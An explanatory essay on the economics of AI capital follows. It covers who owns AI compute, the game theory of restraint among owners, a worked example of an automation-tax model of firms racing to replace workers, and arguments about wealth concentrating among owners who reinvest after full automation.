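# Why owners of AI capital cannot hold back alone, and what an international agreement would have to enforce

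## Who owns AI capital and what restraint means

AI capital is the stock of chips, data centres, models and robots that earns income for its owners. Much of that income comes from AI labour, the work that AI systems do and that employers would otherwise pay people to do. An owner or a state shows restraint when it accepts a loss in order to hold back, for example by automating fewer jobs, sharing profits, slowing development or taxing AI capital. When one owner holds back, the others often share the benefit, but that owner bears the loss alone. All owners might therefore prefer that everyone hold back rather than nobody, yet each might still lose by going first. An international agreement is one proposed solution. Its terms would depend on who the owners are, what they would give up, and how each owner's best choice depends on what the others do.

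### The owners

Ownership has three levels: companies hold the equipment and the models, investors hold the companies, and states host both and sometimes invest themselves.

Five American technology firms own most of the world's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate draws on chip makers' disclosures and analysts' figures and leaves out chips smuggled into China, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentage.

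OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for AI computing power) and Anthropic about 1.2 million. They rented nearly all of this from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as the cloud companies' property. This complicates restraint because if one developer gives up its chips, the cloud company can rent them to another. The developer that gave them up may also have to keep paying. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) reports that the company has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up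 to April 2036, "regardless of actual usage".

The company level also includes firms that replace staff with AI, and there are far more of these. Most rent their AI by subscription and own no chips. They count as owners here because they decide which tasks move to machines and keep the wages they save.

The same companies also appear as investors. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, stakes that Lichtenberg valued at about $161 billion and $147 billion. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. Neither stake carries a vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company organised by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested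 trustees elects most of the board. The special shares that confer those powers earn no income. The people who could order restraint at Anthropic are therefore largely different from the investors who would bear most of its financial cost. An agreement would miss the people in control if it bound shareholders, and would still have to deal with the investors if it bound managers.

States are owners of AI capital in two senses. Some hold shares in companies, as Abu Dhabi does through MGX, a technology investor it launched with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as a founding partner. MGX has since backed three competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and bought a data centre company with its partners. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's paper profit on Anthropic alone at about $20 billion. Other states own little or no AI capital but host it, which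 means that they tax it, license its buildings and supply its electricity. The nationality listed for a chip is a poor guide to which sense applies. For example, the "Chinese" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers companies based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns the chips.

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The investor Charles Fitzgerald puts the total at $720–740 billion in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Epoch AI puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

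The four companies and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc notes that the total mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, and that some of the money has nothing to do with data centres. The figure cannot be read as a yearly rate, but it indicates how much of the build-out the companies have already signed for.

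### Four kinds of restraint

An owner can hold back in one respect while racing ahead in another, so it helps to keep four kinds of restraint apart.

Automating less means keeping people in tasks that AI could do more cheaply. The employer still pays their wages, so competitors that automate can undercut its prices. Employers therefore race to cut labour costs, but the workers one firm dismisses are other firms' customers.

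An owner can also pay out profits to shareholders, workers or a public fund instead of reinvesting them. It then buys fewer chips and data centres than it could have, and rivals that reinvest everything end up with a larger share of AI capital. Some companies currently have little to pay out. Stanciuc reports that the build-out has pushed Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. To pay out more, they would have to invest less or borrow.

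Giving away equity is a variant that needs no cash. In July 2026, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to a US public fund. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Because the plan reportedly covered the leading companies together, OpenAI would not have been the only one to give up equity.

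The calls of September 2026 concerned one kind of restraint, slowing development. A developer may stop altogether or practise pacing, which is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Either way, it risks losing customers and staff to whoever builds the most capable model first.

A state holds back by taxing AI capital when a low rate could attract more of it, and a company holds back by paying the tax when it could move. If only one state raises its rate, some investment goes abroad, so the tax raises less revenue and changes less than intended. Economists use the term "leakage" for the part of a restraint's effect that is lost because activity moves to those it doesn't bind.

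These four races have different participants, and an agreement that ended one would not end the others. A treaty that froze the capabilities of new models, for example, would not stop employers from replacing staff with the models already on sale.

### Two games that look alike

Each of the races stems from an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. Suppose one of two owners gives up 10 to practise a restraint that brings each of them a benefit of 8. The pair gains 6 overall, but an owner deciding alone counts only its own 8 and sees a loss of 2.

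Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. T, for temptation, is what an owner gets by carrying on while the other holds back. R, for reward, is what each gets if both hold back. P, for punishment, is what each gets if neither holds back. S, for the sucker's payoff, is what an owner gets by holding back alone.

| | B holds back | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets R, B gets R | A gets S, B gets T |
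| A carries on | A gets T, B gets S | A gets P, B gets P |

In the example, T is 8 (a share of the other's restraint, at no cost), R is 6 (two shares of 8, less the cost of 10), P is 0 and S is −2. If owner B holds back, owner A gets 8 by carrying on and 6 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on and −2 by holding back. Carrying on is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both carry on and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

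That result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models choose in such situations, illustrates this ordering with two rival states negotiating over autonomous weapons. Each state would most like to build the weapons while the other abstains. Its second choice is mutual limits, its third is an arms race, and its last is to abstain alone.

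Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that restraint achieves nothing unless both owners practise it, as with a danger that a single unrestrained actor can bring about. If both hold back, each still gets 6. An owner that holds back alone loses 10, so S is −10, and the one that carries on gains nothing from the other's effort, so T is 0. R is now greater than T. This is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), in which each player prefers to hold back provided the others do too. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both carry on, because in either case neither owner wants to switch alone.

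The practical difference shows when A is unsure about B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. Holding back then pays for A if

*p* × (R − T) > (1 − *p*) × (P − S).

In the assurance game above, this becomes 6*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* exceeds 62.5%. Anything that raises A's confidence past that point, such as an inspection report or a record of kept promises, can change its decision without a penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so the left side can never exceed the right. A is better off carrying on even if it is certain that B will hold back.

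Restraint then requires a change in the payoffs. In the first example, carrying on is always worth 2 more than holding back, so a fine of 3 for carrying on or a subsidy of 3 for holding back would make restraint the dominant strategy. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect if an owner that cheats later loses the others' cooperation and cares enough about that loss.

A treaty therefore has to suit the game that states are actually in. One that provides only for talks and shared information would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, while heavy penalties might keep states out of an agreement they would have honoured without penalties. A description of a race is seldom enough to tell which game it is. Cobben and colleagues took 604 AI risks that involve several actors, had a language model match each to the standard games it could plausibly fit, and got an average of three games per risk. They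 told the model to be inclusive, which inflates the figure. But when a scenario laid out what each side stood to gain or lose, two human readers agreed on the game in 26 cases out of 30. The dispute over any real race is thus mostly about the payoffs, above all whether T exceeds R.

An assurance game does not guarantee cooperation either. The 15 language models that Cobben and colleagues tested took the jointly best action in 57% of the assurance scenarios on average, compared with 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. This is weak evidence about company boards or governments, but it fits the theory, in which a player who doubts that the other will hold back can reasonably carry on.

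### Why the number of players matters

Real races have more than two players. The classic account of how group size matters is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the American economist Mancur Olson set out to explain why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Olson argues mainly that each member of a group weighs everything it would give up by contributing against only its own share of the benefit, and that this share usually shrinks as the group grows.

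In the earlier example, an owner's restraint costs that owner 10 and produces a total benefit of 16. If all owners share the benefit equally, an owner who acts alone loses a net 2 in a group of two, 6.8 in a group of five and 9.84 in a group of a hundred. Universal restraint would leave each owner 6 better off whatever the size of the group, but the fine or subsidy needed to secure it grows almost fivefold between two owners and a hundred. Olson added that large groups cost more to organise, and that in a small group the others notice who fails to contribute.

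This arithmetic assumes that the benefit has to be divided among the owners, which is not true of all benefits. If restraint averts a catastrophe, one owner's safety takes nothing away from another's, and the loss from acting alone need not grow with the number of owners. It would still be difficult to organise the owners and to notice when one cheats.

Unequal shares also affect whether owners hold back. An owner that receives 70% of the benefit in the example gains 11.2 for a cost of 10, so it will hold back even if nobody else does. Olson saw that the smaller members then contribute little and benefit from what the largest one does. An investor with stakes in several rivals is in a somewhat similar position to the largest owner, because MGX, for example, would collect part of the benefit whether it went to Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. But such an investor may not be able to bring about restraint,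 since even Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

Olson also treated competing firms as a special case. Members of a trade union or a lobby usually welcome newcomers, who help cover the costs. Firms that agree to limit their output do not want new competitors, but they need every existing competitor to join, because a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take the sales the others gave up. A firm that has not yet joined can therefore demand generous terms for doing so.

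Olson's remedy for large groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty given to each member according to whether they contribute. For example, a union might offer insurance only to those who pay their dues. How strong such incentives would have to be for AI capital depends partly on the race in question. A handful of developers compete to build the most capable model, while almost any employer can join the race to replace staff with AI.

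## Firms that replace workers with AI

An employer that replaces staff with AI keeps all the wages it saves, while its rivals bear most of the sales lost through its layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this externality in which firms keep replacing workers even when they foresee the damage. The paper appeared in March 2026, and a later revision keeps the main formulas but narrows the conditions under which they apply.

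### How the race arises

The model describes one sector with *N* identical firms. Each begins with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses what share to hand over to AI. A task costs the wage *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does, so automating it saves

*s* = *w* − *c*.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α (alpha) of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *k*α. A high *k* means that this cost rises quickly.

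Each automated task also puts one person out of work. A new job or public support replaces a fraction η (eta) of that person's wage, and workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the sector's products. For every task automated, the sector's sales therefore fall by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector, so the wages firms save do not return as sales.

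The firms all produce the same amount and sell at the same price, which means that they share total sales equally. When one firm automates a task, it loses only ℓ/*N* in sales and its rivals lose the rest. It goes on automating until the saving from the next task equals the cost of fitting AI to it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales:

*s* = *k*α + ℓ/*N*, so α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

Firms that set a common rate to maximise their joint profit would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at

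α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Where a formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the firms automate nothing or everything.

The first formula does not depend on what other firms do. Their layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whether it automates or not, so the firm has no reason to change its plans in response. The higher rate is therefore a dominant strategy. Forecasts of a slump in spending would not help, because the firms in the model already foresee it. A promise from the other firms to hold back would not help either.

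The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. A monopolist bears the full loss of sales caused by its layoffs, so it chooses the lower rate without any agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the gap to be widest in industries with many competitors, not among dominant technology companies.

### An example with seven firms

Suppose seven firms pay a wage of 1 per task and AI costs 0.3 per task. Workers spend half of their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), dismissed workers recover 30% of their wage (η = 0.3), and *k* is 1. The paper uses these values for some of its charts. The profits below and all later figures for the seven firms come from putting these values into the paper's formulas. The profits do not appear in the paper itself.

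Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces the sector's total sales by 0.35, but the firm's own sales fall by only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. With only two firms, each would automate 52.5%. As the number of firms grew, the rate would approach 70%, twice the joint optimum.

A firm's profit, compared with a world without automation and expressed as a share of its original wage bill, is

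*s*α − *k*α²/2 − ℓ × (the average automation rate of all seven firms).

If holding back means automating 35% and carrying on means automating 65%, this formula gives the four payoffs of a two-player game between one firm and the rest.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | R = 0.061 | S = −0.029 |
| The firm automates 65% | T = 0.106 | P = 0.016 |

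Since T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. In either column, a firm earns 0.045 more by carrying on than by holding back, so all seven carry on and each earns 0.016. They give up almost three-quarters of the gain they could have had from automation. Workers lose more. Their income, including what they recover after a layoff, is 54.5% of the original wage bill when firms automate 65% of tasks, compared with 75.5% at the lower rate.

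### Why most remedies leave the race in place

A remedy has to remove a firm's gain from automating one more task, but a tax on profits only shrinks it. If the state takes half of all profits, the advantage of continuing to automate falls from 0.045 to about 0.023, so the firm still has a reason to continue. The same holds at any tax rate below 100%. How the government spends the revenue can matter, for example if it pays for insurance that replaces lost wages, but then the benefit comes from the insurance, and the profit tax only finances it.

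A universal basic income fails for a similar reason. In the model, everyone receives it, employed or not, so it raises each firm's sales by the same amount whether the firm automates 35% of its tasks or 65%. Higher sales might even attract new firms to the sector, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the loss it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see a role for basic income in protecting living standards while another policy addresses the race to automate.

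Firms could instead share their profits with workers, who would spend part of the money in the sector. No firm in the example would do this voluntarily, because for each unit of profit it gave away, workers would spend 0.5 on the sector's products and the firm would get back a seventh of that, about 0.07. A law could force all firms to share, but even if they had to hand over all their profits, they would still automate about 61% of tasks, because half the money would leave the sector.

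Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, but it doesn't slow them. If dismissed workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, firms would automate slightly more (67%), while the joint optimum would rise from 35% to 50%. The transition insurance that Litan proposes for displaced workers in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* would affect the same part of the model because it also replaces income.

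An automation tax works because the firm pays it on each task it moves from a person to AI. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making those who cause a harm pay for it. The right rate is the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), which is 0.30 in the example. A firm that went from 35% to 65% automation would then pay 0.09 in tax and gain only 0.045, so it would stop at 35% whatever the others did.

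Whether owners would welcome the tax depends on where the money goes. Each firm pays 0.105 in total. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, regardless of how much each automates, profit rises to 0.061. If it spends the money outside the sector, profit falls to −0.044, well below what firms earn in the race. The paper describes displaced workers as the more natural recipients. They would spend half of the money in the sector, but by the same formulas profit would be only about 0.005. The owners' gain from ending the race is therefore too small to fund compensation for the workers the race harms.

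A tax authority would also need to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Rival firms cannot easily check this, which is one reason private agreements are likely to fail, according to the paper. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, though these reveal more about an established firm that cuts its staff than about a new one that uses AI from the start and never had workers to replace.

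Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the diagnosis but would let firms avoid the tax by sharing the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a dividend to displaced workers. In the model, the shorter week and the dividend would help because they keep income with workers. Lower prices would not, because customers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector whatever its prices.

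John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, objects from the left that a tax is too mild for the problem. He reads the model as a restatement of Karl Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on. He therefore thinks society should coordinate investment itself, including how fast firms automate. The model alone does not support that conclusion, because a single tax, set correctly, is enough to solve the problem it describes. The case for wider coordination would have to rest on factors outside the model, such as competition between countries, which Ganz also mentions.

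### When only three firms pay the tax

Suppose three of the seven firms are in a country that introduces the tax and returns the revenue to them as lump sums. The other four are abroad and sell in the same market. The taxed firms cut automation to 35% and the others stay at 65%.

| Who pays the tax | Profit, taxed firm | Profit, untaxed firm | Worker income, taxed firm | Worker income, untaxed firm |
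|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.016 | – | 0.545 |
| Three firms | 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.755 | 0.545 |
| All seven firms | 0.061 | – | 0.755 | – |

The owners of the taxed firms lose by going first, as their profit falls from 0.016 to 0.001. The untaxed firms gain because the taxed firms' workers keep more of their wages and spend part of them on every firm's products. Owners abroad earn 0.061, exactly what they would earn if all seven firms paid the tax, so they would gain nothing by joining. This match is a coincidence of the numbers. A voluntary pact among the three firms would have the same weakness, because its members would still ignore the sales lost by the other four.

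The government of the taxing country has to consider workers' income as well as profits. Worker income rises by 0.21 at each taxed firm while profit falls by 0.015, so the workers gain fourteen times what the owners lose. Unilateral restraint can therefore be a good choice for a state even when it is a bad one for the owners it regulates. This weakens the claim that nobody can act first without losing out, at least where the people who keep their jobs live in the country that acts.

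One caveat is that the model makes restraint look like a small sacrifice for a government. A government that regulated all seven firms would allow no automation, even if it gave a unit of worker income only half the weight of a unit of profit. This is because the model includes wages and profits in money terms but leaves out what customers gain from cheaper or better products.

The example also fixes each firm's share of the market. A firm with higher costs keeps one-seventh of all sales, whereas in practice a cheaper competitor could take its customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine one form of this competition, in which AI also produces more per task than a person and a firm that produces more sells more. Each firm then has a second reason to automate, because it hopes to take sales from the others, but when they all do the same, no firm's share grows.

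Suppose AI produces 10% more per task and spending from outside the sector's workforce is ten times one firm's wage bill. If the three taxed firms automate 35% of tasks and the others 65%, profit at the taxed firms is −0.027 instead of 0.001. The untaxed firms would probably automate even more than 65%, which would add to the loss. A tax covering all seven firms would also have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.45 to hold them at 35%. The workers' gain of 0.21 at each taxed firm is still much larger than the owners' loss, but it depends on the firm staying in business and in the country. The paper warns that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggests coordination between countries or a border charge like those used in carbon policy.

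### What could overturn the result

The result depends most on what happens to dismissed workers. If they find better-paid work, η exceeds 1 and each layoff increases spending. If they ended up earning 20% more than before, for example, the seven firms would automate about 71% of tasks when 80% would maximise joint profit, because each would ignore the extra sales its layoffs bring to the others. The right policy would then be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, and that building data centres creates skilled jobs now. They still expect η to stay below 1, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings.

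Falling wages could also slow the race to automate. If the wage in the example dropped to 0.5, automating a task would save only 0.2 and firms would automate 17.5% of tasks. That is still above the new joint optimum of 2.5%, and everyone who kept a job would earn half as much. The gap between what firms automate and the joint optimum would close only if wages fell to the cost of AI.

If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, each firm would recover more of the demand it created and would automate about 61% of tasks instead of 65%, but the joint optimum would stay at 35%. The gap would close only if owners spent all of their profits there, which is unlikely for ordinary goods because wealthy people save more and buy different things.

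The model has only one sector, so it doesn't track money that leaves that sector. In a whole economy, extra saving by owners should push interest rates down until someone borrows the money to spend or invest. In a piece carried by the financial news site Finviz, a commentator named MacDonell raised a version of this objection to a similar warning from the research firm Citrini. MacDonell argued that production always generates income for somebody, who is likely to spend it, and that the US central bank still had room to cut rates if spending fell.

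The March version of *The AI Layoff Trap* stated that the externality persists even with complete credit markets. The revised version concedes that in an economy without frictions the interest rate would redirect the lost demand, leaving an automation tax nothing to correct. The loss is real if interest rates are already too close to zero to fall far enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future income. MacDonell's point about the central bank counts against the first condition. The second is more plausible, because few lenders would accept the hope of a new job as security.

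Whether it is enough remains open, because the model includes neither condition. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) does model households that cannot fully insure themselves and an interest rate that adjusts until markets clear. Firms in that economy still automate, because automation benefits them and high-skilled workers, but the paper warns against attributing the outcome to a separate shortage of demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are working on a fuller model of their own.

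*N* firms with identical costs may also be in a different game from the one the paper describes. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) starts from the same loss of demand, but in its model a human team is a fixed cost, while the cost of AI rises with use. To use invented numbers, if a team costs 100 regardless of sales and AI costs 1 per sale, the team is cheaper at 120 sales and AI is cheaper at 80. If sales are high when other firms keep their staff and low when they replace them with AI, each firm does best by doing what the others do.

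That is an assurance game, so an agreement could rely more on information and mutual confidence than on a tax. *The Reverse Big Push* places the earlier paper's prisoner's dilemma in the range where changes in demand are too weak to alter which option is cheaper. Falling AI prices would probably move more firms into that range. In the invented example, if AI cost 0.3 per sale, the team would be cheaper only above 333 sales.

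The two papers also disagree about the effect of ownership. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, spending by owners narrows the gap. In *The Reverse Big Push*, local ownership can widen the range of conditions in which firms face a coordination problem, because AI usage fees leave the region no matter who owns the local businesses.

Finally, the race among owners depends on AI being difficult to fit into a business. If *k* fell from 1 to 0.3 in the example, firms would automate everything, and that would also maximise their joint profit, which would be 0.20 above the level without automation. Owners would then gain nothing from collective restraint or from an automation tax that enforced it, while workers would lose 70% of their income. For this case, the revised paper recommends a basic income funded by a tax on profits, since there would no longer be a better policy that works by changing firms' behaviour.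 Owners may therefore support an agreement on automation only temporarily, and their support would disappear just as workers' losses became largest.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Some predictions of large job losses come from people who build AI. A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also doubts that new jobs will fully replace the lost ones, which amounts to predicting that η will stay below 1. The report also cites the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that achieving artificial general intelligence would not ultimately reward workers as the Industrial Revolution did.

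Some employers have acted as the model predicts. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it would cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main cause in over half the cases.

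However, an employer's claim that AI caused a layoff is weak evidence that it did. Brunner (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Anxiety* that companies such as Block, Snap and Amazon hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting the mistake. An executive told The Wall Street Journal that AI had provided "air cover" for the cuts. A company has an obvious reason to blame new technology rather than its own bad planning. If Brunner is right, many of these jobs would have been cut even without AI, and an automation tax would not have saved them.

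Payroll records are better evidence because they do not depend on what companies say about their motives. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study of such records, found that generative AI had significantly reduced job opportunities for people aged 22 to 25. Antonio Casilli disputes this in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, arguing that economists are looking for these workers in the wrong places. Even if the finding holds, it covers only one age group, and hiring of young people can fall for some time while total employment barely changes. The model, however, requires a loss of income large enough to reduce spending across a sector.

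Other critics reject the prospect of mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". His firm invests in technology companies, so he, like Amodei, has an interest in the matter. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* instead attributes weak wage growth to policies that strengthened employers. This is mainly an account of past wages, and it does not rule out larger effects from more capable AI. But it suggests that workers with more bargaining power could keep more of the gains, which would raise spending without a tax on automation.

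In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* still described the pace and size of job losses from AI as uncertain, but urged governments to help workers anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise claim to have found a weakness in how markets work, not a crisis already under way. They propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Customer support, software services and the back offices of banks would be good places to start, because AI is already replacing people there.

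That test could miss the race. In the seven-firm example, profits rise until firms have automated 35% of their tasks and then fall, but at 65% they are still 0.016 above the level without automation. Anyone who compared profits before and after the layoffs would see a small improvement but could not directly observe the larger gain that the firms had missed.

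## Owners who reinvest more and outgrow the rest

Owners of AI capital who reinvest more of their profits can outgrow the rest without harming them, whereas firms that race to replace workers damage each other's sales. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after full automation this could continue until the heaviest savers owned almost everything. Philip Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts an interview podcast. In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless redistribution, wars or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

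### The brake that automation could remove

Until now, machines have needed people to run them. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so each extra unit of capital earns less than the last. Wages rise because workers become scarcer relative to machines. An owner who saves more gets richer but lowers the return every other owner receives.

The strength of this brake depends on how easily firms can swap capital for labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of labour relative to capital rises by 1%, firms use σ% more capital per worker. When σ is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, and as capital accumulates, its return falls fast enough to shrink the owners' share of total income. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes and the owners' share grows.

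Suppose owners receive 40% of all income, workers receive 60%, and capital per worker doubles. With σ at 0.5, the return on capital falls by 75% relative to wages, and the owners' share drops to 25%. With σ at 2, the return falls by 29% relative to wages, and the owners' share rises to 48.5%.

Trammell and Patel accept the standard view that σ has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They expect σ to pass 1 once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots. Capital would then stay useful as it multiplied, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

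### How reinvestment changes shares

If two owners start with equal amounts of AI capital and each earns 20% a year on it after replacing worn-out equipment, the one that reinvests all its profits will grow its capital by 20% a year, while the one that reinvests half will grow its capital by 10%.

| Year | Owner reinvesting everything | Owner reinvesting half | First owner's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
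| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 85% |
| 40 | 1,470 | 45.3 | 97% |

After 20 years the first owner holds 85% of their joint capital. Restraint has left the second with a smaller share and less capital than it could have had, but it still has 6.7 times the capital it started with. It has also had profits worth 5.7 times its original capital to spend or give away.

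At a return of 5% a year, the first owner would hold only 62% after 20 years. One owner can outgrow another in any economy where capital earns a return, but as long as labour is scarce, accumulating capital lowers that return and the gap widens slowly. Full automation could keep the return high, and the gap would matter more because capital would earn most of society's income.

Trammell and Patel expect the richest owners to also earn higher returns, since large investors can pay for better advice and invest in private companies that are closed to the public. They report that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), lasting differences in returns are enough to concentrate wealth at the top. Trammell later sounded less worried about access to private companies, saying in a June 2026 interview with Patel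 that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different future, in which the distribution of wealth stays roughly frozen after the transition to advanced AI. Trammell and Patel agree that inequality would level off if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. But inequality would start growing again if even a small group persistently saved more. In the past, heirs often squandered the fortunes of such savers, or foundations gave them away. Longer lives, and trusts that forbid heirs to spend the capital, would make that less likely.

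### When a smaller share matters

An owner who only wants to live well has little reason to mind falling behind. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why someone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should care that somebody else owns a galaxy, and answers that people often rightly fear inequality because wealth turns into power.

An owner's share of total capital also matters when owners bid for something in fixed supply, such as land with a good electricity connection. If both owners in the example always bid the same fraction of their wealth, the price of a site rises 22.5-fold in 20 years, as does their combined capital. By then the second owner has 6.7 times as much wealth as at the start but can afford only 30% as many sites. For now this affects a small part of the economy, since Trammell and Patel put natural resources at around 5% of global income.

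In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes "contest goods", whose value comes from having more of them than one's rivals. They include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services and political persuasion. Outspending a rival helps more in some contests than in others. Once both sides in a lawsuit have good lawyers, the evidence may decide the case however much more they spend, whereas a sufficiently large military advantage could make victory almost certain. States therefore have a stronger reason than most companies to fear losing share.

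Political influence is harder to measure. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Control of companies is a more immediate concern, because shareholders who don't buy new shares when a company issues them usually lose voting power. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are an exception because they carry no voting rights.

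### How far the drift could go

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the owners' share of income but doubts that it would approach 100%. Rapid progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a further 3% for waiting, new capital has to earn 33% before depreciation, however much capital already exists. Once it earns less, accumulation stops. Accumulation could therefore stop when owners receive 70% or 80% of income and workers earn the rest.

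This limits how far capital as a whole can grow, but it doesn't protect an owner who holds back in the meantime. Obsolescence can even put that owner further behind. Suppose the 20% return in the example is 50% earnings minus 30% depreciation. An owner who pays out half of those earnings reinvests only 25% of its capital's value each year while losing 30%, so its capital shrinks by 5% a year, to 36% of its original value after 20 years. An agreement to share profits would therefore have to define profit after depreciation, and owners could argue over how quickly their chips lose value.

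In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that some people never seem to have enough capital, and that they would save the most and end up with most of the wealth. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, answered that this depends on the returns to capital, which would fall if people had all they wanted from machines. The rich would then have less reason to invest and would consume more. But he had no reply to the possibility that wealth could become so concentrated that a few exceptions would be enough for Trammell's prediction to hold.

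A related objection is that customers will always pay for some things because a person made or performed them. Trammell concedes in the Forethought essay that this would slow the fall in labour's share of income, but he thinks new products would keep drawing spending away. He compares this to original Coca-Cola, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other companies invented alternatives. The analogy is imperfect because people don't value soda for being made by a person.

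*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives some further support for the drift towards owners who reinvest more. In its model, automation shifts income to people who live off capital and save more of their income, and their savings help pay for more machines. Capital can therefore keep accumulating even where further technical advances reduce output at the margin.

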